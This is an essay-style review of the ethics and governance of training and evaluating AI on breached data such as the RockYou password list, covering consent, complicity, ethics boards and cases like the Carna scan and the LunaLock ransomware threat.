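# The ethics and governance of training and evaluating AI on breached data

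## What breached data is and how it reaches AI systems

Breached data is information that became available to outsiders through a hack, a leak or an accident. It includes lists of passwords, copies of company databases, private messages and confidential documents. Computer security researchers have studied such material since at least the late 2000s, often to learn how people choose passwords and how online criminals work, and they have long argued over whether they should. The argument now extends to AI, because developers can train a model on breached data, knowingly or not, and can also use it to test what a model can do. These uses raise ethical questions about the people whose information is in the files, and governance questions about whether universities, conferences, lawmakers or AI companies set the rules.

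### Hacks, leaks and accidents

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) offers a definition that also works well for AI. It covers data collected as a result of the exploitation of a vulnerability in a computer system, an unintended disclosure by the data's owner, or an unauthorized leak by someone with access.

Most people use "hacking" to mean exploiting a vulnerability. In October 2015 hackers broke into Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers, and released the whole site, including private messages, source code, email addresses and passwords. In a leak, someone who already has access to the data releases it, as Chelsea Manning did in 2010 when she passed 700,000 US government documents to WikiLeaks. An unintended disclosure may involve no culprit, as when somebody leaves a storage folder open to the internet and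 anyone who finds the address can read the contents.

Because the definition depends on how the data got out, it covers many kinds of material. Thomas and colleagues discuss diplomatic cables, the files of a Panamanian law firm, malware source code and the customer records of websites that sell attacks on other websites. Their archetypal example is the password dump, a file of passwords posted online. Even a password on its own can be sensitive, because people build passwords from names and birthdays.

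Scraped data, unlike breached data, is collected by a program that visits web pages and copies what any visitor could see. Two researchers, Poor and Davidson, were already scraping Patreon's public pages when the site was hacked. Their data and the hackers' dump described many of the same projects, but only the dump held private messages. The distinction is not always this clear. In 2010, a group called Goatse Security found an AT&T web service that returned a customer's email address to anyone who sent it the serial number of the SIM card in that customer's iPad. The group collected 114,000 addresses this way. The method resembles scraping, since the group only sent requests and kept the answers. Thomas and colleagues treat it as the exploitation of a vulnerability, which seems right because AT&T had not meant to make the addresses public.

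People whose books and films are pirated meant the public to see them and object to copying without permission or payment, whereas most people whose data is breached never meant to publish it and object to the exposure. The categories can overlap, because copyright may also cover material in a breach.

Data that was left open, with no sign that anyone took it, is harder to classify. A recent example comes from 302.ai, a service that passes its customers' requests on to large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of the company's files in a cloud storage folder that anyone could open. Nearly all of the volume was images, video and audio. The folder also held more than 144,000 logs of users' prompts and the models' answers, and some logs contained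 dates of birth and home addresses. Several came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that malicious actors had downloaded the files.

The 302.ai files are best described as an exposure, not yet as breached data. The disclosure was apparently unintended, which fits the definition, but Thomas and colleagues write of data that someone *collected* as a result. No one is known to have collected the 302.ai files, though an outsider has little means of telling who visited an open folder. Any copy that surfaced later would be breached data. 404 Media reported on a similar case in which an app called Chat & Ask AI had a misconfigured database that let an independent security researcher, who goes by Harry, reach 300 million messages from more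 than 25 million users. Harry extracted and analyzed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. That sample is breached data because Harry collected it, even if the reasons for doing so were good.

### RockYou

This literature often refers to the breach of RockYou, a San Francisco company that made slideshow tools and games for social networks such as MySpace and Facebook. IAPP (2010), the association of privacy professionals, dates the breach to December 4, 2009. The attacker used SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form that expects ordinary text. If the site doesn't check the text, its database runs the commands. Prince (2009), in *RockYou Hack a Reminder to Consider Data Stored in the Clear*, reported that the breach exposed email addresses and passwords from more than 32 million accounts. The security firm Imperva had learned of the flaw while monitoring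 hacker forums and warned RockYou, which fixed it, but by then someone had already got in and posted some of the data. The full password list later spread online.

RockYou had stored the passwords in plaintext, exactly as its users typed them. FTC (2012), the US Federal Trade Commission's notice of its settlement with the company, describes how the site asked people for their email password when they registered. It later prompted them to create a separate RockYou password but let them enter the same one again. Anyone holding the list could try each password on the email address next to it. The agency also alleged that RockYou had collected details from about 179,000 children aged 12 and under without their parents' consent. RockYou agreed to pay $250,000 over the children's data and to submit to outside security audits every other year for 20 years.

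The list was so useful to researchers because its passwords were in plaintext. A careful site stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and compares hashes when someone logs in. A more careful site first adds a random string, called a salt, to each password, so that two people with the same password get different hashes and an attacker cannot prepare a table of hashes in advance. Anyone who obtains a hashed dump has to guess passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches.

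Recovering passwords from hashes leaves gaps that RockYou's list does not have. *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (2017) gathered a large collection of dumps, excluded those that contained only salted hashes, and ran guessing tools on the remaining hashes for a week. This yielded about 461 million plaintext passwords, 93% of the total. The missing 7% are passwords that are hard to guess, so a dump recovered from hashes under-represents strong passwords.

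It is also large enough to give precise counts. *DALock* (2020), a paper about limiting wrong guesses at login, gives 32,603,388 accounts and 14,341,564 distinct passwords. The password "123456" occurs 290,729 times, a figure repeated in *Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing* (2018). An attacker could therefore have opened 0.89% of the accounts with a single guess at each. Surveys are a poor way to get such numbers. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) that volunteers may hand over passwords they do not really use.

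Once several groups had used RockYou, later groups had another reason to choose it, because results on the same list are easier to compare. *MoPE* (2025), which presents a password-guessing model (a program that learns from leaked passwords how to guess others), still uses RockYou almost sixteen years after the breach.

### Three routes into AI work

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model's output fits the examples better. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it good at one task. Evaluation keeps the parameters fixed and measures how well the model does on a set of problems, preferably ones that were not in its training data. Unlike evaluation alone, training can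 leave pieces of breached data inside the model, where someone may later be able to recover them.

Some developers deliberately train on breached data, and doing so takes very little effort. The public dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning, includes an entry called "rock_you" with 14,344,391 leaked passwords. Its stated purpose is training models to guess and crack passwords. The person who hosts the original list removed names and email addresses from it, and is quoted in the entry as hoping that the lack of other hosts was not "because hosting them is illegal."

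AI companies also collect breached data. *Massive data leak from AI development company exposes almost 14 million records* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October that a company called Vibetech had gathered data from different breaches and then accidentally left it accessible online. Vibetech may not have trained on it, since a company could want such a collection for other reasons, such as warning customers whose passwords have leaked. Still, Vibetech collected the data deliberately, and its carelessness exposed the same people a second time.

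Breached data can also enter training sets by accident. Large language models learn from huge collections of web text, much of it gathered by crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. No person reads all of this text. If someone posts a dump on an ordinary web page or pastes a password into a public forum, a crawler can copy it along with everything else.

Users sometimes put secrets on such pages themselves. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) reported that in July 2026 search engines were listing conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had shared through public links. Some contained résumés, details of cryptocurrency wallets, or API keys, which are credentials that let a program use a service on its owner's account. Many of these users presumably did not expect strangers to find the links through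 a search, so this is a mild form of unintended disclosure. Search engines use crawlers too, and a page that one crawler can reach is usually within reach of others. That does not mean any of these keys ended up in a training set, but security researchers have found working credentials in large web datasets. When credentials enter a dataset this way, nobody has chosen to use breached data, so no one would think to ask for an ethics review.

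The remaining route is evaluation. Researchers usually test a password-guessing model by measuring what share of a leaked password list it guesses correctly. Tran and colleagues describe one study that used more than 130,000 passwords leaked from a Chinese railway ticket site, half for training and half for testing.

General-purpose models are tested differently, with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer system. The designer of an evaluation must choose between real stolen records and invented ones. If the records are real, the tester keeps a copy of the breached data for as long as the test is in use. If they include a credential that still works and the model tries it, the model enters a real person's account.

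### Principles, boards and two ways of judging

Computing research has had its own statement of ethical principles since 2012, when the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report. Older research ethics grew up around medicine, where a doctor enrolls patients one at a time. A security researcher with a download link can acquire 32 million people in an afternoon, none of whom will hear about it. Thomas and colleagues summarize the report's four principles, and RockYou gives an idea of what each involves:

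- **Respect for persons.** Researchers must treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and give extra protection to those who are less able to. RockYou's users included children.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers must keep possible harms as small and possible benefits as large as they can, and use safeguards. With a password list, that could mean encrypting the file and making no attempt to link passwords to names.
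- **Justice.** Risks and benefits should fall fairly across people, and not along lines such as race. A study of RockYou puts its risks on RockYou's former users, while better password rules would help everyone.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Research should in general obey the laws that apply to it and serve the public, and researchers should be open about their methods so that others can repeat the work.

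These can conflict. Openness favors publishing the dataset along with the paper, and beneficence favors keeping it locked up.

An ethics board, a committee that reviews proposed research before it starts, is largely responsible for applying the principles to a particular project. US institutions usually call theirs an institutional review board, or IRB. Boards exist mainly because researchers are biased judges of their own projects. A board can spot harms that the researchers missed and suggest safeguards or a better design. It has a special role with breached data because the Menlo Report makes it responsible for protecting the interests of people whose consent cannot be obtained.

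Research ethics boards are often poorly suited to reviewing work on breached data. Many were set up in response to medical scandals before the 1970s, and some still look for a subject resembling a patient, but a file of passwords has no obvious equivalent. Thomas and colleagues complain that such boards lack the expertise to judge computing research and can delay it by months, whereas their own board at Cambridge aims to answer simple cases in five working days. Few of the published papers they audited mention a board's approval. A university's board also has no authority over what data a private company uses in its models.

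Much of the disagreement about breached data goes back to an older one in moral philosophy. Someone who judges by consequences asks whether a use leaves everyone it affects better or worse off than they would have been without it. Someone who judges by rights asks whether the use violates a particular person's claim, such as a claim to privacy, and does not accept that benefits to other people automatically make up for a violation. Suppose a researcher uses an offline computer to count how often each RockYou password occurs, and publishes only statistics that reveal no passwords. The study makes nobody's account less safe, so it is acceptable to someone who judges by consequences if it is of any use. Someone who judges by rights could still object that users gave those passwords only to RockYou.

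The Menlo Report draws on both approaches, since beneficence weighs outcomes and respect for persons does not, but it has no formula for trading one off against the other. Researchers often don't need one. Thomas and colleagues treat human rights, not only privacy, as a baseline for this research. They cite the extrajudicial killings of suspected drug users and dealers in the Philippines in 2016. A researcher who accidentally revealed names from an online drug market's data could have gotten people killed, and no serious version of either approach would excuse that.

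## Does using stolen data add to the wrong of the theft?

A researcher who downloads the RockYou list did not break into RockYou. The break-in was wrong and nobody can undo it, so the remaining question is whether studying the passwords makes matters worse. Researchers who use breached data mostly think it doesn't, and their argument usually has four premises:

1. The data is already public.
2. Attackers already have it.
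3. Studying it does no further harm to the people in it.
4. The results help defenders.

They conclude that the study is permissible. But any of the four premises could be false, and some critics would reject the conclusion even if they were all true.

### Who relied on which premise

Thomas and colleagues looked at how password researchers justified their work. Kelley and colleagues argued in 2012 that the leaked passwords were already public, and that their research would not increase the harm because they made no attempt to connect passwords to real people. They also argued that attackers could build cracking tools from the same lists, so system administrators would benefit from findings that helped them set better password rules. Ur and colleagues took the same view in 2015, when they compared real-world cracking with the methods in research papers.

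Other researchers used parts of this argument and also cited precedent. Dürmuth and colleagues built OMEN, a password cracker that outperformed its rivals, and tested it on password lists from MySpace, Facebook and RockYou. They wrote that the lists were public, that they had handled them carefully and that several earlier studies had used them. Das and colleagues, who studied how people reuse passwords across sites, also pointed to earlier studies. They mentioned an ethics board's approval as well, but it covered a survey they ran alongside, not their use of leaked passwords.

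Bonneau made the narrower claim that he had taken care not to make public any user data that wasn't already public. Thomas and colleagues conclude from this that it is wrong to make a leaked password database easier to get, even for someone who had no part in leaking it. Bonneau also defended this kind of research on a 2012 panel of security researchers. He thought the scientific potential of illicit data was too large to ignore. Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues record his proposal in *It’s Not Stealing If You Need It*. He suggested borrowing the ethics of "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws in order to get them fixed. Researchers would help no one act maliciously, tell the company about the leak if it didn't already know, and ask an ethics board or similar body to review the study.

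The same defence appears outside password research. Conti was a ransomware group that encrypted victims' files and charged for the key. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used more than 168,000 of the messages to work out how the group ran its business, and traced over $80 million in likely ransom payments to Conti and its predecessor. They considered whether the leak alone should rule out all later use, and decided that the benefits to society outweighed a minimal increase in risk. The chats were already widely available, and the researchers had found nothing in them that identified a person. They did not try to identify anyone, and they left out members' real names that others had already published.

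I would expect most readers to approve of this study, but the claim about harm fits it awkwardly.

 

Gray and colleagues point out that Conti's members had their salaries sent to cryptocurrency exchanges that check customers' identities, which gives police a way to trace them. A member who goes to prison as a result is worse off because of the study. The member may deserve that harm, but anyone defending the study must then justify the harm rather than deny it. Some of Conti's employees did not know they worked for criminals, and they have a better claim to be left alone.

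### What "public" means

Breached data is public in the sense that outsiders can find it, but nobody entitled to release it chose to do so. Dittrich, a member of the 2012 panel who served on an ethics board at the University of Washington, argued that stolen private data on a public website "is still private data." US federal rules on research with human subjects support this view because they define private information partly by what people could reasonably expect when they handed it over, and a later theft doesn't change what they expected. Dittrich's university counts a dataset as public only if the people who prepared it meant it for public use.

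Even in the first sense, some data is more public than other data. People can find many password dumps with an ordinary search engine, while other databases circulate mainly on underground forums. *Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of violent far-right extremists that used hacked data from two websites, Iron March and Gab. The Internet Archive once hosted the Iron March database, and copies are still easy to find. To get the full Gab data, the researchers had to apply to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that gives it only to verified journalists and researchers.

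A researcher who makes stolen data easier to get can add to the harm of the theft, even if the data was already available. Poor and Davidson (2016), in *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data*, describe the case of Mark Burnett, an independent security researcher who had long collected usernames and passwords from data dumps. Students and academics kept asking for his collection, and in 2015 he put 10 million logins online after removing the names of the sites they came from. Burnett said that no plausible further harm could come of it, because all of the data was already available. But if it had been easy to get, fewer people would have needed to ask him. His release saved everyone, including criminals, the work of collecting it. A better defence of the release is that removing the site names made the logins less useful for breaking into accounts.

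People can object to records being circulated more widely even when those records are legally open. Poor and Davidson give the example of a New York newspaper that obtained the names and addresses of local gun owners through a freedom of information request and caused an uproar by publishing them.

### Attackers, precedents and new products

The claim that "attackers already have it" is usually true of some attackers but seldom of all of them. For example, after someone released the source code of Mirai, a program for hijacking internet-connected devices, in 2016, many new groups of hijacked devices based on it began operating. Publication had given the code to people who could not have written it themselves.

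How a person uses stolen data matters more than who else has it. Thomas and colleagues contrast two services built on leaked passwords. Criminals had access to leaked data in both cases, but LeakedSource helped them use it by selling access to password hashes, and even to cracked passwords, until the authorities shut it down and arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned tells people whether their own details have leaked, and never gives out passwords.

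Appealing to earlier studies is the weakest part of the defence. An earlier study may have been unethical, or it may have used the same file for a different purpose. Researchers can also keep citing precedents without anyone adding a new reason. Karami and colleagues studied a leaked database from a "booter," a website that sells attacks on other websites, and said they would publish no identifying information that wasn't already known. Santanna and colleagues then studied databases from 15 booters and cited Karami's procedures as their ethical justification. Those procedures may well have been adequate, but someone still had to check that they suited the new databases. Some conferences now warn authors not to rely on precedent.

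Training a model makes the third premise, that study does no further harm, harder to defend. Counting passwords produces a table of numbers, whereas training a password-guessing model produces a tool that other people can run without the original list and that can suggest likely passwords which were never on it. The model still works after the dump is taken offline. The fact that the list was public does not settle how much danger the model adds, which depends on how it compares with the cracking tools attackers already use.

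A model trained on stolen data can also reveal information that the thief never had. At the 2012 panel, Schechter imagined researchers finding thousands of stolen medical records online and using them to train a program that predicts a degenerative mental illness. Anyone could then run the program on the same records and learn which patients were probably ill, including some whom no doctor had diagnosed. In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, Boustead and Herr similarly warn about using leaked messages to train an algorithm that identifies LGBTQ people from their writing.

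Much password research does benefit defenders. The benefit is harder to find when a company trains a general chatbot on web text that happens to include a dump, since nobody learns anything about passwords that way. Not everyone thinks benefits are enough to justify using stolen data. Chiasson, another of the panelists, would allow some use of stolen datasets but wanted researchers to show that no conceivable harm would come to the victims. She ruled out serving the greater good at the expense of a relatively small number of people. Few studies could meet her standard if "conceivable" is taken literally, but it does put the burden of proof on the researcher.

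### Complicity

Even if a study leaves nobody in the data worse off, critics can object that the researcher is profiting from a crime and so takes some part in it. Poor and Davidson decided against using the hacked Patreon data partly because they might be legitimizing criminal activity. They had asked for advice on a mailing list of internet researchers, where a few people said they would not use the data and nobody said they would use it without reservations.

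People who say that using stolen data makes a researcher complicit in the theft may mean that the use expresses approval of the theft, rewards the thief, or creates demand for more thefts. A researcher can do much to avoid appearing to approve by saying that the theft was wrong. Such a disclaimer does much less to reduce rewards or demand, because those depend on what thieves gain when the data is used.

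Philosophers and doctors debated this question long before people leaked data online. Douglas (2018), in *Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?*, applies the older arguments to data from the internet and concludes that internet researchers face the same problems as researchers in other fields. The usual comparison is with Nazi doctors' experiments on concentration camp prisoners, which included immersing some of them in icy water to study hypothermia.

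Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, describe several kinds of complicity that might apply. Drawing on Thomas Aquinas, they suggest that using the data is a kind of flattery, because it endorses the research that produced it, even if the user doesn't mean to. Failing to denounce the methods is another kind of complicity. They also describe a Catholic tradition that grades cooperation with evil by how remote it is. The Vatican considered it acceptable to take a COVID-19 vaccine with a distant connection to abortion, because the patient cooperates only passively. Farahani and Janhonen think a scientist who knowingly picks a Nazi dataset is closer to the wrong, because the scientist freely chose to build on it. By that standard, someone who downloads a dump of stolen data is more involved than someone who later benefits from better password rules based on it.

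*The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* takes the opposite view.

*The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that a causal link to past wrongdoing does not make present research unethical, and that researchers ought to go ahead if the benefits are large enough. Boustead and Herr cite a survey of physicians, medical scientists and bioethicists in which a majority said they would use data from unethical experiments if it was scientifically valid and necessary to preserve life. Farahani and Janhonen would permit some use if a board that includes representatives of the victims approves it.

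Breached data differs from the Nazi data in several ways. The Nazi experimenters tortured and killed people, and a typical breach involves neither, so someone who would allow the use of Nazi data to save lives could allow a count of RockYou passwords for a smaller benefit. But researchers can sometimes replace breached data with something better, while nobody can repeat the hypothermia experiments. Poor and Davidson mention a group that devised a safe way to share password statistics and persuaded Yahoo to release figures covering 70 million users. Most people whose data was exposed in a recent breach are also still alive, so careless use can hurt them directly.

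The largest difference between using Nazi data and using hacked data is in the incentives. The Nazi doctors can no longer be rewarded, although Farahani and Janhonen worry about the message that using their data sends to later scientists. People who steal databases are still active and can see who wants the results. But the Nazi doctors ran their experiments to get data, so a scientist who uses it fulfills their purpose, while most hackers are not trying to help science.

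Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, use the Nazi comparison to argue that research on hacked data is problematic by default and needs a specific justification. In an interview, ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, Ienca accepted that data which hackers upload to a public repository is public from a legal point of view, but denied that this makes it ethical to use. The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* summarizes their six requirements:

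- **Uniqueness.** The researchers could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
- **Benefit.** The study has high social value, which clearly outweighs the possible harm.
- **Consent.** The researchers get consent from identifiable people or, where that is impossible, go ahead only if the risk is minimal and the benefit obvious.
- **Traceability.** They keep a record of where the data came from and how they obtained it.
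- **Privacy.** They say when they have used identifiable data without consent, and what they did to protect the people in it.
- **Review.** An ethics board approves the project.

Waldek and colleagues used these requirements to get approval for their study of Iron March and Gab. Their case for uniqueness was strong because Iron March had closed, its users had written without much fear that outsiders were watching, and Gab was blocking people who tried to scrape it. Poor and Davidson's project would have failed the same test, because they could study crowdfunding by other means and, as they put it, wanted the Patreon data but didn't need it.

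Only the traceability requirement bears directly on the thief's incentives. Ienca told ETH News that being open about the source should keep other scientists from feeling driven to steal data. That might work on scientists, who have reputations to lose, but it is less clear why it would deter hackers, who might welcome the credit.

### What the thief wanted

Whether use encourages theft depends on what the thief hoped to gain. Someone who steals passwords to sell them gets nothing from an academic who downloads a free copy years later. Whoever took RockYou's list in 2009 almost certainly did not expect a 2025 paper about password guessing to mention it. Buying stolen data can encourage theft because the money goes to the thief or to someone who trades in such data. Use can also encourage theft when the user's interest is known in advance, since a thief can plan around it.

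Dittrich worried about that kind of planning. He wrote after the panel that if researchers could avoid ethics review by calling stolen data public, people might steal data specifically to make it available to researchers. He gave no example. The password researchers Weir and colleagues came closer to admitting an interest in future thefts when they called it a "mixed blessing" that nobody could study the passwords people use for bank accounts until a relevant breach occurred, though they weren't asking for one.

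Boustead and Herr (2020) propose that researchers first find out how the data was collected, how it got out, and who then spread it. Researchers should also ask whether the leaker had a reason to alter or withhold part of it, and should describe all this in the paper. Boustead and Herr are largely concerned with accuracy here. Their example is Russian intelligence, which broke into US sporting agencies and political parties and then passed material through WikiLeaks to make it look less partisan. A researcher who took those files at face value could be wrong about what they showed.

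The same inquiry helps with incentives, because it may reveal what the leaker wanted. A study that widely publicizes files from an intelligence operation may serve the planners' aims. The Conti leaker apparently wanted to hurt a criminal gang, and a study that helps police trace the gang's money serves that aim too. If the study encouraged somebody to leak another gang's chats, many people would count that in its favor. Gray and colleagues also checked the data, as Boustead and Herr recommend. They compared Bitcoin addresses in the chats with known Conti addresses, and noted that gaps in the logs matched times when police had disrupted the group. The proposal's weakness is that leakers often hide who they are, so the researcher may have to guess at the motive.

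### The Carna scan

A case close to the one Dittrich imagined came to light in March 2013, when someone announced in an anonymous email that they had scanned every address in IPv4, the numbering system that most of the internet then used. The sender had used a botnet, a network of devices controlled without their owners' permission. The botnet, which the sender called Carna, consisted of about 420,000 devices that still had default passwords or none at all. The sender released 9 terabytes of logs and, as Help Net Security's *Researcher ropes poorly protected devices into botnet to map the Internet* reported, hoped that other researchers would find them useful.

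*Internet Census 2012*, the author's own account, says in a section called "Be Nice" that the software changed no passwords, ran at the lowest priority and disappeared when the device restarted. These precautions reduced the harm to the devices' owners, but running the software was still unauthorized use of their property.

Many researchers disapproved of the Carna botnet scan but used its data anyway. In *Carna botnet scans confirmed* (2013), a blog post, the internet measurement group CAIDA checked whether the scan had really happened. CAIDA had access to a darknet, a large block of unused internet addresses where any arriving traffic is unsolicited. The number of probes reaching it rose between April and September 2012, consistent with Carna's logs. But the logs also wrongly listed many of the unused addresses as active, and CAIDA estimated that this kind of error could affect about 3%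 of the records. It also noted ethical problems with both collecting and using the data.

Malécot and Inoue compared the scan with traffic on their own unused addresses and realized they had a list of the devices Carna had broken into. Anyone with that list could have broken into the same devices, so they kept it confidential while they looked for an acceptable way to deal with it. Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann found numerous technical faults in the data. They concluded that the scan had been unethical because it made no technical contribution, but they did not say whether others should use the results. Thomas and colleagues add that researchers at the time could have legally run their own scans and obtained better results.

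The Carna botnet's author wanted researchers to use the data, so using it helped fulfill the purpose of the crime. The reward was limited because the author was anonymous and couldn't take professional credit for citations, but it may still have encouraged imitators. A speaker at the security conference TROOPERS (2016) argued against encouraging this kind of work, while noting that the dataset was by then widely hosted.

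What a study reports also affects the incentive to collect data illegally. CAIDA's post reported that the Carna scan was genuine, which must have pleased the person who ran it. Krenc and colleagues reported that this illegal scan of the whole internet had produced poor data and no technical advance, which might discourage the next person. Because both groups used the data, a rule against any use would have prevented the criticism as well as the endorsement, and it is not clear that such a rule would have done more to discourage another scan like Carna.

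### LunaLock

A ransomware group called LunaLock used AI training as an extortion threat. Around August 30, 2025, a message appeared on Artists&Clients, a website where people commission work from independent artists. 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models* reported that LunaLock claimed to have stolen and encrypted the site's data. Unless the owners paid, the group would publish users' personal data and "submit all artwork to AI companies" for training. It wanted $50,000, according to Security Affairs' *LunaLock Ransomware threatens victims by feeding stolen data to AI models*. Cyber Daily's *New LunaLock ransomware group emerges with unique extortion tactic* (2025) described the site as the group's first and, at that point, only victim.

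LunaLock did not explain how it would submit the art. Dataconomy's *LunaLock ransomware hits Artists&Clients with AI training threat* (2025) suggested the group could leave an open database online for AI companies' crawlers to find. The article also quoted security researcher Tammy Harper, who considered this the first known case of a ransomware group using AI training as a threat.

LunaLock wanted the site to pay a ransom, and it used the prospect of AI training to frighten artists into demanding that the site pay. An AI company that trained on the art would pay LunaLock nothing, so the usual argument that the user rewards the thief doesn't describe this case well. AI companies affect the thief's incentives earlier, by making the threat more or less believable. If artists think that developers will train on whatever their crawlers pick up, LunaLock's threat can frighten them even if no developer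 would knowingly accept stolen art.

LunaLock's threat to give the stolen art to AI companies may not have added much pressure to pay. The group was already threatening to publish users' personal data, which could be reason enough, and some of the artists may have assumed that AI companies had copied their public work long before. The threat still gives developers a reason to check where their data comes from, whether or not one more batch of pictures would change a model. Refusing stolen art after an attack would keep it out of the model, but to weaken the threat, developers would need to announce the policy beforehand and give artists some reason to believe that crawlers follow it too.

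## Consent when the people in the data cannot be asked

LunaLock threatened to give the artists' work to AI companies without asking them, and researchers who download a breach seldom ask the people in it. Most other research on people begins by asking them. A person gives informed consent by agreeing to take part in something after learning what it involves. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* gives the elements that writers on medical ethics often list: disclosure of the facts, comprehension, voluntariness, competence to decide, and the consent itself. The Nuremberg Code, a response to the Nazi experiments, called a subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*). Thomas and colleagues note that early work on research with computer-monitored data also stressed the right to withdraw. Agreeing at the outset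 is not enough, because people often learn what a study is like only after it has started.

Breach victims have not given informed consent to research. RockYou's users typed their passwords to log in, and nobody mentioned research. They cannot withdraw from studies they have never heard of. Accepting a website's terms of service does not amount to consent either, partly because few people read them. Waldek and colleagues cite an experiment with 543 people, most of whom ignored the terms. Those who opened them spent about as long as it takes to scroll to the "accept" button. Even a careful reader would have agreed only to what the company might do with the data. None of the research that Thomas and colleagues reviewed had obtained consent for using breached data.

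### What researchers offer instead

Researchers usually turn first to an ethics board. In Australia, a board can waive consent if a project meets nine criteria, including sufficient protection of privacy. A board can insist on safeguards, but it cannot consent on anyone's behalf, and its members may know little about what a particular victim would object to. Boards also disagree about which projects they should review. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews and surveys on this, including a survey of staff at 59 US boards that found no consensus on which social computing studies need review.

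Anonymization means removing names and other identifying details, or replacing them with codes. It lowers the risk that a study exposes someone, but it does nothing for a person who objects to the study itself. It is also unreliable, because a record with enough details can identify someone even without a name. *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, a University of Wolverhampton guide to reviewing projects that use such datasets, quotes a joke that treats "we anonymised the data" as a sign that something is about to go wrong. The risk of identification is greater with breached data because the original file is often still online, where anyone can match records against it.

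Researchers can appeal to the public interest as a reason for going ahead without permission. The British Society of Criminology, for instance, may allow covert research where "the ends might be thought to justify the means." But researchers nearly always think their work benefits the public, and Poor and Davidson ask who gets to decide whether they are right.

Presumed consent comes closest to actual consent because it depends on what the people in the data would say if someone asked. Whether they would agree is a factual question, and the available evidence is not encouraging. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of Twitter users in which 61.2% did not know that researchers used tweets and 64.9% thought researchers should not do so without permission. Those users had posted in public, and I would guess that people whose private messages were stolen would object more.

 

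The same literature suggests that people object less to studies of whole populations. Social media users, for example, accept research that tracks depression across a population much more readily than research that assesses individuals. A researcher who only counts passwords therefore has a better case for presuming consent than one who reads messages.

### A hiring system and a request to delete

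Researchers cannot presume consent from people who have already refused it. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents a hypothetical case. A company matches job applicants with jobs using an AI system that the public believes is biased by race and gender. Hackers steal everything, including past applications, the system's decisions and the model itself, and post it online. A research group downloads a copy. Many of the applicants then publicly ask for the stolen data to be deleted everywhere, and all the public copies disappear.

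The researchers still have the data and can either study it or do nothing. They want to find out whether the system is biased, count the applicants it wrongly held back, and propose fixes. They would publish nothing that identified an applicant, but they would have to keep the data afterwards in case the company challenged their results.

Kohno and colleagues first apply utilitarianism, which favors whatever produces the most well-being overall. Finding a suitable job makes people better off, and in the scenario, the system's future users are expected to far outnumber the people harmed by the theft. On this view, the researchers should therefore study the data. The conclusion also holds if well-being means happiness or getting what one prefers. The applicants who asked for deletion would be less happy and would not get what they prefer, but the people who would benefit greatly outnumber them.

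The rights-based analysis follows Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as a means. The applicants still have a right to privacy after the theft, and they have explicitly asked for deletion. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, which the study might help to protect, but using the current applicants' files against their wishes treats them merely as a means. The researchers should therefore leave the data alone. They cannot write to the applicants for permission either, because they would have to take the contact details from the stolen files.

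The two approaches disagree this clearly because Kohno and colleagues designed the scenario to make them disagree. They assume, for example, that anyone who loses a place to a fairer system will still find a job they want. They also consider only the effects of this one decision. A utilitarian who thought about general rules might worry about what happens once people learn that researchers keep stolen job applications after being asked to delete them. In EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, Ienca raises the related concern that careless use of hacked data could undermine public trust in science.

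Kohno and colleagues treat duties as absolute, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think a duty can give way to a more pressing one. Someone with that view could weigh the applicants' privacy against other people's right to a fair chance at a job, and might approve the study. The disagreement would then be about how much a refusal counts, which is closer to the question real ethics boards face.

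In the scenario, many applicants, but not all, asked for deletion. Some of those whom the system rejected might want to know why. The researchers cannot identify them without opening the files, and they cannot treat an applicant's silence as consent. Kohno and colleagues suggest that real researchers could consult representatives of both the breach victims and the people whom a biased system might harm, or even let those representatives lead the decision. That would give the applicants a voice as a group, though the decision could still override the wishes of individuals. Real researchers might also be able to test a hiring system with invented applications instead of stolen files.

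### Patreon and Ashley Madison

Poor and Davidson at first disagreed about whether to use the data dumped from the Patreon hack. One thought the data was now public, like a newspaper archive, and the other thought that using it would fail several ethical tests. They wanted only the project data that had been public before the hack, but they doubted that they could reliably separate it from private information, and they might have seen private messages just by cleaning the files. The other internet researchers they consulted most often raised concerns about respect for the users and their consent.

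Lack of consent cannot fully explain why the researchers refused to use the breached Patreon data. They had originally planned to scrape Patreon's public pages without asking each user's permission. The difference that seems to have mattered more is that scraping would have collected only what users had chosen to make public, while the breached data mixed this with information they had not.

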